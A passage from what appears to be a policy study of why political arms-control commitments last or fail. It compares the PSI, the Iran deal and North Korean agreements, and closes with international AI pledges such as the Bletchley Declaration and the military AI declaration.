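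Record-keeping has been less reliable. The Proliferation Security Initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* page shows nothing between 18 October 2023 and 14 November 2025, when eight notices appeared at once, four of them about events held in 2023. For two years, a small government looking for guidance, or a journalist checking whether the PSI was still active, would have found no sign on the PSI's website of the meetings that had taken place.

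The PSI meets two of the three tests of durability, since states still endorse it and maintain it through exercises. Outsiders cannot tell how well participants observe it, which is the third test, because they would need to know how often participants received a credible warning and did nothing.

### Four arrangements compared

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the OSCE also rest on political commitments, and they have progressively more staff.

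| | PSI | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Wassenaar Arrangement | OSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 48 | 42 | 57 |
| Staff | None | None; Japan's mission in Vienna is the point of contact | About a dozen, in Vienna | About 2,000 in the early 2020s, most of them in field missions |
| Common budget | None | None for staff | Members share the secretariat's costs | About €138 million in 2021 |
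| What needs consensus | Procedure in the expert group | Guidelines, control lists and new members | Control lists and new members | Nearly everything, including budgets, senior posts and missions |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group shows what can happen when no one is responsible for convening meetings. Supplier states formed it after India's 1974 nuclear test and published their guidelines in 1978, but then held no plenary meeting until 1991. Governments kept applying the guidelines, but these did not cover many dual-use goods, and Iraq bought such goods for its secret weapons programme. The members agreed on a dual-use list in 1992, after the Gulf War exposed that programme. They have met regularly since then, with a rotating chair and Japan handling the paperwork.

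A secretariat might have shortened the gap by scheduling a meeting. It is less likely that its staff could have produced the dual-use list earlier, because suppliers had commercial reasons to avoid new controls until Iraq embarrassed them. The group's later record suggests that a point of contact is enough for routine work when members want to meet.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members exchange information on arms deliveries and refused licences, and its secretariat keeps the records and prepares the meetings. The exchanges and meetings have continued despite Russian vetoes that led other members to put draft controls into their own law. The United States did so for quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment in September 2024, with easier licensing for countries that had adopted similar rules. The European Union added such items to its common control list a year later. Experts at Wassenaar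 meetings had already worked through much of the technical detail, which made it easier for these governments to adopt similar controls separately. The secretariat had helped to keep those meetings going, but it could not adopt the draft controls itself.

The OSCE has by far the largest staff and has suffered most from disputes. In July 2020, its members failed to renew the terms of its four most senior officials after Azerbaijan and Tajikistan objected to some of them. The posts stayed empty until December, while deputies and other staff kept the offices running. In later years without an agreed budget, the organisation spent money in instalments based on its 2021 budget. It could still pay salaries and prepare meetings, but its money bought less each year as prices rose, and staff could not easily plan new work.

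The OSCE's staff could not keep its largest field operation open after Russia refused to extend the mandate in March 2022. Hundreds of monitors had been reporting on the fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. In November 2022, the secretariat started a smaller programme in Ukraine, funded by states' voluntary contributions, which did not require Russia's consent. It helped with work such as clearing mines but did not replace the monitors.

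The PSI has had fewer open disputes than the OSCE because of how it makes decisions and who belongs to it, not because of the size of its staff. PSI participants don't need a common decision to stop a ship, so an unwilling member can stay out of an operation but cannot veto it. A control list or a field mission needs an agreed text, which any member can block. The OSCE also deals with wars between its own members, while the PSI's main targets, North Korea and Iran, have never joined the PSI.

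Staff seem to preserve routines and records. Wassenaar has kept its files in order and the OSCE functioned for five months without its leaders, whereas the PSI did not update its website for two years. The PSI could fix its record-keeping at little cost by borrowing two or three officials from participating governments. They could publish notices on time, remind expert-group members of the help they had offered, and keep a confidential list of any interdictions that governments were willing to report. But the Wassenaar and OSCE secretariats could not supply the agreement that their members lacked, and a few officials would be far from enough to persuade China to join the PSI.

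## What happens when a government changes

A secretariat can keep records when officials leave, but it cannot make a new government accept its predecessor's promises. A president who makes a political commitment on executive authority can normally end it the same way, without a vote. Domestic opponents never had to approve the commitment, so they lose little by campaigning against it. Successors do not always abandon such commitments. Reagan campaigned against the SALT II treaty but then observed its limits for years. The risk is greatest when a commitment must last a long time and one of the main political parties rejects it, as was the case with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

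### The terms of the Iran deal

On 14 July 2015, Iran concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union (the E3/EU+3). Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons usually need about 90 percent. Iran also agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium. In return, the other parties would lift most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

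The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would monitor uranium for 25 years, starting at the ore-processing plants, and the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years. A Joint Commission of all the participants would handle disputes, and ministers would meet at least once every two years.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a participant that suspected a serious breach could take it to the deal's joint commission, then to ministers or an advisory board, and back to the commission, which normally took up to 35 days. It could then notify the UN Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping UN sanctions lifted. Otherwise the sanctions returned. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Iran had no comparable way to respond if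 the United States reimposed its own sanctions. It could complain to the commission and then stop complying with the deal.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018) reported the inspectors' findings from February 2018, three months before the United States withdrew.

| Subject | Limit | Finding in February 2018 | Iran's later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges at Natanz | 5,060 of the oldest type, for 10 years | No more than 5,060 | Dropped all limits on numbers in January 2020 |
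| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent, for 15 years | No higher than 3.67 percent | About 4.5 percent in July 2019, 20 percent in January 2021, 60 percent in April 2021 |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg (300 kg as uranium hexafluoride), for 15 years | 109.5 kg | Passed the limit in July 2019 |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment for 15 years | No enrichment and no nuclear material | Resumed enrichment in November 2019 |
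| Access | Daily access to Natanz and Fordow on request, among other rights | Inspectors had this access and visited every other site they needed to | Ended the extra inspections in February 2021 |

The inspectors were still evaluating whether Iran had undeclared nuclear activities, and Iran had not answered their questions about a plan for naval reactors. But Iran was complying with every numerical limit they reported on.

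### How the United States left

The EU promised not to reimpose its sanctions, but the drafters carefully limited the American promise to "the U.S. Administration", acting consistently with the roles of the president and Congress. The participants also put off the main legislative steps for up to eight years, until October 2023, by which time the United States was certain to have had a new president. The US government would then ask Congress to end certain sanctions, and Iran's government would seek ratification of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

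In November 2015 the State Department told Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, in a letter that Lawfare quoted, that the Iran nuclear deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement" and that nobody had signed it. Pompeo became secretary of state in April 2018, and Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May.

American law made it easy to withdraw from the Iran nuclear deal. Congress had left its main sanctions laws in place, and the president suspended the sanctions through waivers that he had to renew every few months. A 2015 law also called for him to certify every 90 days that the suspension was justified, so a president who disliked the deal had to keep acting to preserve it. Trump refused to certify it in October 2017 and stopped the waivers the following May. His main complaints were that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles or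 Iran's support for armed groups, so Iranian compliance could not have satisfied him.

Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve its trade. They largely failed, because the United States threatened foreign companies with sanctions and most preferred to keep their American business. In May 2019 Iran began abandoning the limits in steps, usually about 60 days apart, and said it would reverse these steps if it got the promised economic benefits. It had declared in 2015 that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part".

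Iran's parliament then gave the breaches legal backing. In December 2020, after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, it passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions relief came. Joe Biden tried to revive the deal from 2021, but Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden could not give one. The talks stalled in 2022. They had other problems, including an IAEA investigation into old traces of uranium, but Trump's withdrawal had clearly made any new American promise worth less.

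### The return of sanctions

In August 2020 the United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran through the nuclear deal it had left. Thirteen of the other 14 members of the Security Council rejected its right to do so. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025 to begin restoring the sanctions. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further.

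The resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted won only four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September 2025, three weeks before the procedure for reimposing them was due to expire. Russia and China refused to recognise their return. The procedure had survived the American withdrawal and still worked as its drafters intended, but it could only punish Iran, not restore the limits on its nuclear programme or bring back the inspectors. Iran declared the deal over in October.

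Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since they were bombed. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and the highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Iran has kept inspectors out even though its safeguards agreement with the IAEA is legally binding.

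After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum in June to end the fighting and start nuclear talks, but it collapsed within a month. Iran had promised ships free passage through the Strait of Hormuz "for 60 days only" (Associated Press, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). Iran thought this let it manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls afterwards, while the United States insisted that the strait stay free. Iran attacked ships that used a route outside its control, and American airstrikes followed. The US Treasury issued sanctions relief on 21 June and revoked it on 7 July, according to Just Security's *Expert Q&A* (2026).

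On 12 November Trump said that the United States did not need a deal and told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the memorandum, to focus on domestic matters, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). As of early December, no agreed limits on Iranian enrichment were in effect.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The Clinton administration reached an earlier nuclear deal with North Korea in October 1994, after the North had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down its working reactor at Yongbyon and the plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, and about 8,000 used fuel rods went into sealed storage.

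*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) explains that the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors and supplies of heavy fuel oil, ease trade restrictions, and move towards diplomatic relations. Each side put off what the other wanted most. North Korea would accept full inspections only after "significant completion" of the reactor project, and would dismantle its old reactors when the new ones were ready.

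Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of Congress, and many of them regarded the deal as appeasement. Congress paid for the oil reluctantly, and shipments often came late. The target date for the reactors was 2003, but the international consortium building them did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The United States eased its main trade restrictions only in 2000. By the end of 2005, South Korea had given the consortium $1,455 million, Japan $499 million and the United States $405 million, most of it for oil and administration.

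George W. Bush took office in 2001 with advisers who distrusted the framework, but his administration kept sending North Korea oil. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret uranium enrichment programme. They said the North Koreans admitted to it, though Pyongyang later denied having such a programme. The framework named only plutonium facilities, but it committed the North to take steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that ruled out enrichment. Koch and colleagues reasonably count the programme as a violation. The programme's size remained uncertain until 2010, when North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a plant with 2,000 centrifuges.

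The consortium suspended oil deliveries from December 2002. North Korea then cut the IAEA's seals, expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The change of president helps explain the American response to North Korea's cheating, though not the cheating itself, which probably began under Clinton. The United States could have treated uranium as a separate dispute and tried to keep the plutonium freeze, which inspectors had monitored for eight years, but officials who had never liked the bargain had little reason to try. The late deliveries left North Korea with less to lose when the oil stopped, though they did not justify a secret programme.

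### The Leap Day deal

On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea announced another exchange of commitments. The North would stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and let inspectors return, and the United States would provide 240,000 tonnes of food aid. The North's leader, Kim Jong Il, had died the previous December, so his son Kim Jong Un inherited well-advanced talks.

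The two governments published separate statements instead of one agreed text, and neither statement mentioned satellites. On 16 March, North Korea announced that it would launch one. American negotiators said they had warned that any satellite launch would break the deal, since the rocket uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. North Korea replied that a satellite launcher was not a missile. It launched the rocket on 13 April, but the rocket failed soon after take-off. The United States cancelled the food aid.

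The negotiators must have known about the disagreement, because North Korea had also described its 2009 rocket launch as a satellite launch. A written sentence on satellites might have prevented the deal from being announced, but that would have done less damage than announcing it and losing it in 16 days.

### Would a treaty have saved the Iran deal?

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the Obama administration helped bring about the American withdrawal by making a political commitment instead of seeking ratification. The argument has some merit. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Ratification would have required many Republicans to vote for the agreement, and some of them would have found it awkward to support withdrawal three years later.

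Obama did not have enough votes in the Senate to make the Iran deal a treaty. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. In September 2015 only 42 senators sided with him, just enough to block a resolution against the deal. *Elements of Its Own Demise* also criticises the administration for not negotiating an approval procedure with Congress in advance. Such a procedure might have required only simple majorities, but the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. Stricter terms might have won over more members, though Iran would have had to accept them.

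A rough calculation shows how good the odds of ratification would have to be. Let h be the chance that an election produces a hostile president, and e the chance that such a president leaves the agreement. If these chances stay the same, the agreement survives n elections with probability

S = (1 − h × e)^n.

The Iran deal's 15-year limits spanned four presidential elections. In an invented example, each election has a 50 percent chance of producing a government hostile to the deal, and such a government has an 80 percent chance of withdrawing from a political commitment. The commitment's chance of surviving all four elections is then 0.6^4, or about 13 percent. If ratification halves the chance that a hostile government withdraws, the chance of survival rises to 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. But a treaty must first get through the Senate, so it is more likely to last 15 years only if the chance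 of approval is above 13/41, or about 32 percent. In 2015 that chance was close to zero. The comparison leaves out the value of any years of restraint before a withdrawal.

Ratification does not stop a determined president from leaving a treaty either. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump left the INF and Open Skies treaties. When Iran sued the United States in July 2018 over the renewed sanctions, it relied on a 1955 treaty of amity, the first document in the International Court of Justice's *Annexes to the Application Instituting Proceedings* (2018). That October the court ordered the United States to exempt goods such as food and medicine from the sanctions. The same day, Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the treaty, which the Senate had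 approved in the 1950s.

### What anchors a commitment at home

Legislation helps most when the commitment continues unless somebody acts to end it. Licensing laws keep limits on missile exports in place this way, although a government can still reinterpret the guidelines behind them. Under the Iran deal, sanctions relief depended on waivers that lapsed unless they were renewed, and Iran's law of December 2020 likewise meant that Iranian compliance would end unless somebody acted to continue it.

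The American halt to nuclear testing suggests that budgets and agencies can matter more than a statute. The 1992 law that suspended American tests also banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. India's tests in 1998 lifted that ban, but the United States did not resume testing. By then the Clinton administration was paying the weapons laboratories billions of dollars a year to maintain warheads with supercomputers and non-nuclear experiments. Many laboratory scientists had opposed a test ban, but the programme gave their institutions work and money that did not depend on testing. The laboratory directors also assess every year whether the arsenal needs a test, so a president who wanted to resume testing against their advice would have to explain why they were wrong.

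An agency with different priorities can also damage a commitment. In September 2005, four days before American diplomats and five other governments issued a joint statement on North Korea's nuclear programme, the US Treasury acted against a bank in Macau over money laundering, which froze about $25 million in North Korean funds. Koch and colleagues report that North Korea refused to carry out the statement until it got the money back, which took until June 2007. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in the meantime.

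Early benefits create supporters who would lose something if a new government withdrew. The nuclear deal let Iran sell more oil from January 2016, but few American companies gained from it. Boeing agreed in December 2016 to sell Iran Air 80 aircraft, with deliveries due to start in 2018, but the Trump administration revoked the licence before Boeing had delivered any. Boeing would have been a more useful ally for the deal if it had already had aircraft in production and customers paying for them, rather than only orders.

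Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled the core of the Arak reactor before sanctions relief began. These steps made the deal easier to defend in Washington, but they also made it easier for the United States to leave, because it kept much of what it had gained. A new government has more reason to stay in a deal if both countries receive something early and would lose further benefits each year by leaving.

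## Which features go with survival

The United States left the Iran deal after less than three years, although inspectors had daily access to Iran's main enrichment plant. No inspector checked the tactical weapons that Washington and Moscow promised in 1991–92 to withdraw, yet both governments carried out most of the cuts. The table below compares the main cases to find features that go with survival more reliably than inspection does. Its last column gives the three tests of durability in order: whether participants endorse, observe and maintain the commitment.

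| Commitment | Years | Reciprocity needed | Breach visible | Regular meetings | Inspection | Secretariat | Written into national law | Endorsed / observed / maintained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban understanding | From 1962 | Yes | Mostly | No | No | No | No | In 1970: yes / yes / partly |
| Helsinki Final Act | From 1975 | In part | Yes | Yes | No | Since the 1990s | No | Yes / not by Russia / yes |
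| SALT II limits | 1979–86 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | No | No | Ended; until then yes / partly / partly |
| Soviet test moratorium | 1985–87 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Ended; only Moscow observed it |
| Stockholm and Vienna Documents | From 1987 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Since the 1990s | No | Yes / not by Russia / no new text since 2011 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | From 1987 | In part | Seldom | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes / mostly / slowly |
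| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives | From 1991 | In part | No | No | No | No | No | On and off / mostly / no |
| Nuclear test moratoria | From the 1990s | In part | Except very small tests | Yes | Not yet | Yes | In part | Yes / yes, with one disputed charge / yes |
| Agreed Framework | 1994–2002 | Yes | Plutonium only | In part | Plutonium only | In part | No | Ended; until then yes / partly / partly |
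| Hague Code of Conduct | From 2002 | In part | Launches only | Yes | No | No | No | Yes / unevenly / yes |
| Proliferation Security Initiative | From 2003 | No | No | Yes | No | No | In part | Yes / unknown / yes |
| Leap Day deal | 2012 | Yes | Yes | No | Promised | No | No | Ended within weeks |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borrowed | Weakly | Ended; the United States left in 2018 |
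| Russia's missile moratorium | 2019–25 | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No | No | Ended; observance disputed |
| New START limits | From February 2026 | Yes | In part | No | No | No | No | Russia only / perhaps / no |

### Entries open to dispute

Reciprocity is marked "yes" where a government tied its restraint to a rival's, or would have fallen behind by holding back alone. The 1991 initiatives are marked "in part" because Bush planned to act regardless of what Moscow did, but both sides kept the option of sending naval weapons back to sea. The missile regime is also marked "in part" because a supplier that holds back alone loses sales but not military strength against the other suppliers.

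Breaches of the Iran deal were visible largely because inspectors were there, so the columns for inspection and visible breaches overlap. Under the Agreed Framework, inspectors monitored the frozen plutonium plants but had no access to the secret enrichment programme.

Several commitments relied on staff employed by other bodies. The test moratoria have no secretariat of their own, but the test-ban treaty's organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring network and holds the meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency did similar work for the Iran deal. The consortium in the Agreed Framework had staff, but their job was to build reactors. The Hague Code's participants meet yearly in Vienna, and Austria does the clerical work.

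The entry on national law for the Iran deal is "weakly" because American sanctions relief rested on temporary waivers. The entry for the moratoria is only "in part" because the American law on nuclear testing stopped forbidding tests in 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement are left out because they work much like the missile regime and share most of its members, so including them would count one design three times.

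### Pairs of cases

Inspection worked in Iran but could not save a deal whose terms Trump rejected. The American government had to renew sanctions relief every few months, whereas later governments had nothing to renew once the warheads covered by the 1991 cuts had been dismantled. Many of the tactical weapons had also lost their supporters. The two cases suggest that inspection matters less than whether each government still wants what it agreed to and how often it has to renew its commitment.

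The OSCE and the missile regime are useful to compare because Russia belongs to both. The OSCE had about 2,000 staff and had held meetings for decades when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The missile regime had no staff and a Russian chair, yet its technical experts agreed on some changes to the control list that October. The outcomes probably differed because the Final Act forbade a war that Putin had decided to fight, while the missile guidelines did not, and Western licensing officers could go on applying the guidelines whatever Russia did.

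The Vienna Document's main rules on notice and inspection date from 1986, and they worked well when both alliances feared an accidental war. In 2022 Russia ignored them. The document's features were nearly the same in both periods, so they can't explain the change.

The clearest pattern in the table concerns reciprocity. Of the nine commitments that fully depended on it, six have ended. None of the six that did not fully depend on it has ended, although Russia has badly broken the Final Act. The pattern is weaker for regular meetings. Two of the eight commitments with full regular meetings have ended, compared with three of the six without any.

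### Why the table cannot prove causes

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only 15 cases. Most combinations never occur, so a case often has no counterpart that differs from it in just one feature.

Governments also choose the features together, based on the difficulty of the task. Of the three commitments under which inspectors worked, two have ended and the third has little practical effect between Russia and the West. But states ask for inspectors when they distrust each other and have a lot to lose, so this record doesn't show that inspection causes commitments to fail.

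The entries on meetings are partly circular, because holding meetings counts as part of maintaining a commitment. The judgements about reciprocity may be biased by hindsight, since it is easier to see that a commitment depended on a rival's conduct after the commitment has collapsed. The table also covers famous cases and leaves out quiet military understandings that worked or failed without anyone writing about them.

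### Do lasting commitments ask for little?

A promise may last because it is very easy to keep. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted other scholars' finding that states usually comply with treaties even without much enforcement, but not the conclusion that enforcement is unimportant.

They compare the mistake to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She counts wrong notes at 15 concerts in her district and 15 in a district that made no cuts, and finds equally few in both. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States choose their treaties in a similar way, and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break.

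What corresponds to the difficulty of the music is depth, or how much an agreement changes what states do. Downs and colleagues argue that deeper agreements need heavier punishments. The repeated game shows why. Suppose that a rival notices cheating after one period, arms for m periods in response, and then returns to restraint. Cheating gains T − R once and loses R − P in each period of punishment, so restraint holds if

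T − R ≤ (R − P) × (d + d² + … + d^m).

With d at 0.95 and the earlier payoffs of T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the gain from cheating is 2, and two periods of punishment are enough to deter it. If a hypothetical deeper agreement raises R to 4 and T to 13, the gain is 9, and the punishment must last four periods. The sum in brackets can never exceed 19, however long the punishment, so for some agreements no punishment is long enough to deter cheating. In Downs and colleagues' trade example, both countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. A 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

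They find most American arms control agreements after 1945 shallow. By their account, SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Their example of an ambitious agreement with weak enforcement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent heavier than announced, and the historian Robert Kaufman found that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

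The table fits this argument fairly well. The Hague Code and the interdiction initiative have lasted and require little of most participants, while the Iran deal and the Agreed Framework required a great deal and ended. The missile regime may be the best evidence, because the United States reinterpreted the regime's central rule only after Chinese drone sales had increased the disadvantages of keeping it.

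Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whose work has drawn criticism, thought that states usually break rules because the wording is unclear, because they lack the means to comply, or because circumstances change. They therefore thought clarification and help work better than punishment. Unclear wording played a part in the disputes over "central storage" and North Korea's satellite launch, but it does not explain a secret enrichment programme. Even in the launch dispute, North Korea probably knew how Washington would react.

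An agreement can look shallow and still change what a government does. SALT II left room for more warheads, but it led Reagan to dismantle a submarine that some officials wanted to keep. Some useful agreements also involve no temptation to cheat. If two armies both fear an accidental war, each gains by announcing its exercises. Downs and colleagues themselves expect such agreements to need little enforcement.

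They also concede that deep cooperation can last without much enforcement if the parties' interests change, which may be what happened in 1991. They doubt that the treaties of that period were as deep as they look, because depth would be measured against what the Soviet government had planned to do without them, and that government was disappearing. The same doubt applies to the presidential initiatives.

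### Larger studies

*Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, Nelson's 2013 doctoral dissertation, covers 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010, all involving the United States, and any resulting agreements. Thirty-five produced an agreement. Student researchers recorded the features of each, and Nelson acknowledges that a second round of coding would have been desirable to check their consistency.

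States violated 12 of the 35 agreements. The rate was lowest, at one in seven, for agreements that combined limits on weapons with measures to make military activity more open. It was three in 11 for agreements on nuclear weapons alone and three in seven for those on openness alone. Two of these last three cases were minor, such as late notices of troop movements under the Stockholm rules. The third was the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which Nelson counts as a breach of the Helsinki Final Act.

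Nelson then scored each agreement from 0 to 7, with one point for being broad and one for each of six kinds of provision: verification, data exchange, review conferences, warnings, lines of communication and other confidence-building measures. States withdrew less often from agreements that scored 4 or more. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add such provisions to a political commitment, but the evidence is limited because only three agreements scored 6 or 7 and the score can't show which provision helped.

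Later events have also weakened the result. Of the 35 agreements, 24 were still in force when Nelson wrote. Nelson credited the durability of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe to its intrusive confidence-building measures, although Russia had already suspended its participation. Russia has since left that treaty, and the INF Treaty, Open Skies and New START have ended or lost their main members. All four had unusually detailed arrangements for checking compliance.

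*(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos 2016) uses a better sample to study a different question, how states design treaties. It draws 234 treaties at random from those registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Just over half provide for monitoring, and about half provide for settling disputes. International organisations take part in monitoring for 63 percent of the disarmament treaties, but for less than a quarter of the other security treaties. The typical treaty runs for a fixed period, which Koremenos explains as protection against an uncertain future. States may refuse to join a treaty if they see no way to leave it.

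The study provides evidence that governments fit a treaty's features to the problem, so a simple comparison of features and lifespans is misleading. It does not measure how long treaties survive. In *Information & International Agreements*, Koremenos and Raustiala (2010) expect states to rely on their own observation when anyone can see a breach, on complaints when its victims can see it, and on regular inspection when the evidence is secret. A test moratorium fits the first case, and a freeze on plutonium production fits the last.

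### From treaties to political commitments

The reasoning about secrecy should also apply to political commitments, since a hidden centrifuge plant is equally hard to find whether the promise against it is legal or political. The numbers apply less well because the random sample contains only registered, legally binding treaties. Nelson includes at least ten non-binding agreements, among them the Final Act and the missile regime, but leaves out unilateral steps and doesn't compare how long binding and non-binding agreements last.

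Written provisions are also a poor guide to how some commitments work in practice. Koremenos and Raustiala note that earlier research on environmental treaties found that much of the review of parties' conduct happened outside the formal texts. This is probably even more true of political commitments, where a point of contact or a yearly meeting can develop without a change to the text.

Governments often stop carrying out a political commitment without formally withdrawing from it, so a study that counted only withdrawals would overstate how durable these commitments are.

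### How treaties have ended

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after almost 30 years. The INF Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe were each in force for about 31 years. Open Skies had been in force for 18 years when the United States left in 2020. All four treaties were legally binding, but that did not stop Washington and Moscow from ending them. The same two governments also ended most of the failed political commitments in the table.

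Still, these treaties lasted a long time. The United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three years, and none of the other five political commitments that ended lasted much more than eight. Treaties also tend to end with more warning. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the missile defence and INF treaties, but it could leave the Iran deal simply by announcing it.

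Legal form may explain some of the difference in lifespan, but selection probably explains a good part of it, because treaties that win ratification start with broader support. The domestic opposition that kept SALT II and the Iran deal from becoming ratified treaties also made them easier to abandon. The Helsinki Final Act and the Missile Technology Control Regime have already outlived all four treaties, though Russia's conduct shows that a commitment can survive without restraining its participants.

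### Arms control between enemies

The strategist Colin Gray thought neither form nor features mattered. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that hostile states arm because of their political quarrels and will not give up weapons they need for those quarrels, and that once the quarrels fade, agreement becomes easy but no longer matters much.

Dodge (2026) restates this view for American policymakers in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. Dodge argues that negotiating does not improve relations between rivals, and that Washington keeps its agreements while adversaries break inconvenient ones and use the talks to restrain American programmes. Some of this fits the cases well. The largest cuts came in 1991, when the Cold War was nearly over. Soviet emigration rose and fell more with the general state of relations than with the review meetings, and the Vienna Document failed when Ukraine most needed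 it.

Dodge overstates the case, however. Moscow withdrew thousands of tactical weapons after Bush's speech, contrary to the paper's claim that no adversary reciprocated American unilateral reductions. The United States has also been less faithful to its commitments than the paper suggests. It openly exceeded the SALT II limits, and it left the Iran deal while inspectors were finding Iran within the deal's limits.

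The strongest reply to Gray is that enemies can still share particular interests. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached the Cuban understanding at the most dangerous moment of the Cold War because both wanted to avoid a nuclear war. India and Pakistan have kept their test moratoria through repeated fighting. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and continued to observe most of the SALT II limits for three more years. Each government had to prefer mutual restraint on one subject to the likely alternative, but it did not have to trust the other side in general.

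Gray's argument is more convincing in a narrower form. Hostile states rarely keep a promise for long once it blocks something they badly want, such as American cruise missiles in 1986 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But hostility rises and falls, and a commitment that is easy to keep while relations are bad can still be in place when governments want to use it, as the Helsinki review meetings were when Gorbachev came to power.

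## What AI pledges contain and how far they have been kept

Most international promises about artificial intelligence are also political commitments, and nearly all date from 2023 or later. They mainly concern frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) and the companies that train them, known as frontier AI developers. These companies and individual researchers have also made their own promises. Many of the texts require so little that a signatory could hardly break them, so their wording needs as much attention as the record of compliance.

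### Promises by states

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants "resolve" to cooperate, study the risks and support a research network. The only date it gives is 2024, when the participants hope to meet again. It says developers have a strong responsibility for safety and encourages them to be open about their plans, but developers did not sign it.

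The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is more specific. The United States launched it in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The text, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists ten measures that states should take, including testing military AI throughout its life, training the people who use it, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

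The drafters wrote "should" for each measure, but the endorsing states also promise that they "will" implement them all. They promise to publish "appropriate information" on how they do so, but each state decides what is appropriate, and there is no deadline. Endorsing states have met since, but mostly to help each other. UN Web TV's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* describes their work as expert exchanges, sharing good practice and training.

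The first version of the Political Declaration called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for such control. Their promise is narrow and probably easy to keep, since neither government seems to have wanted a computer to make that decision. Outsiders could not easily tell if either side broke the promise.

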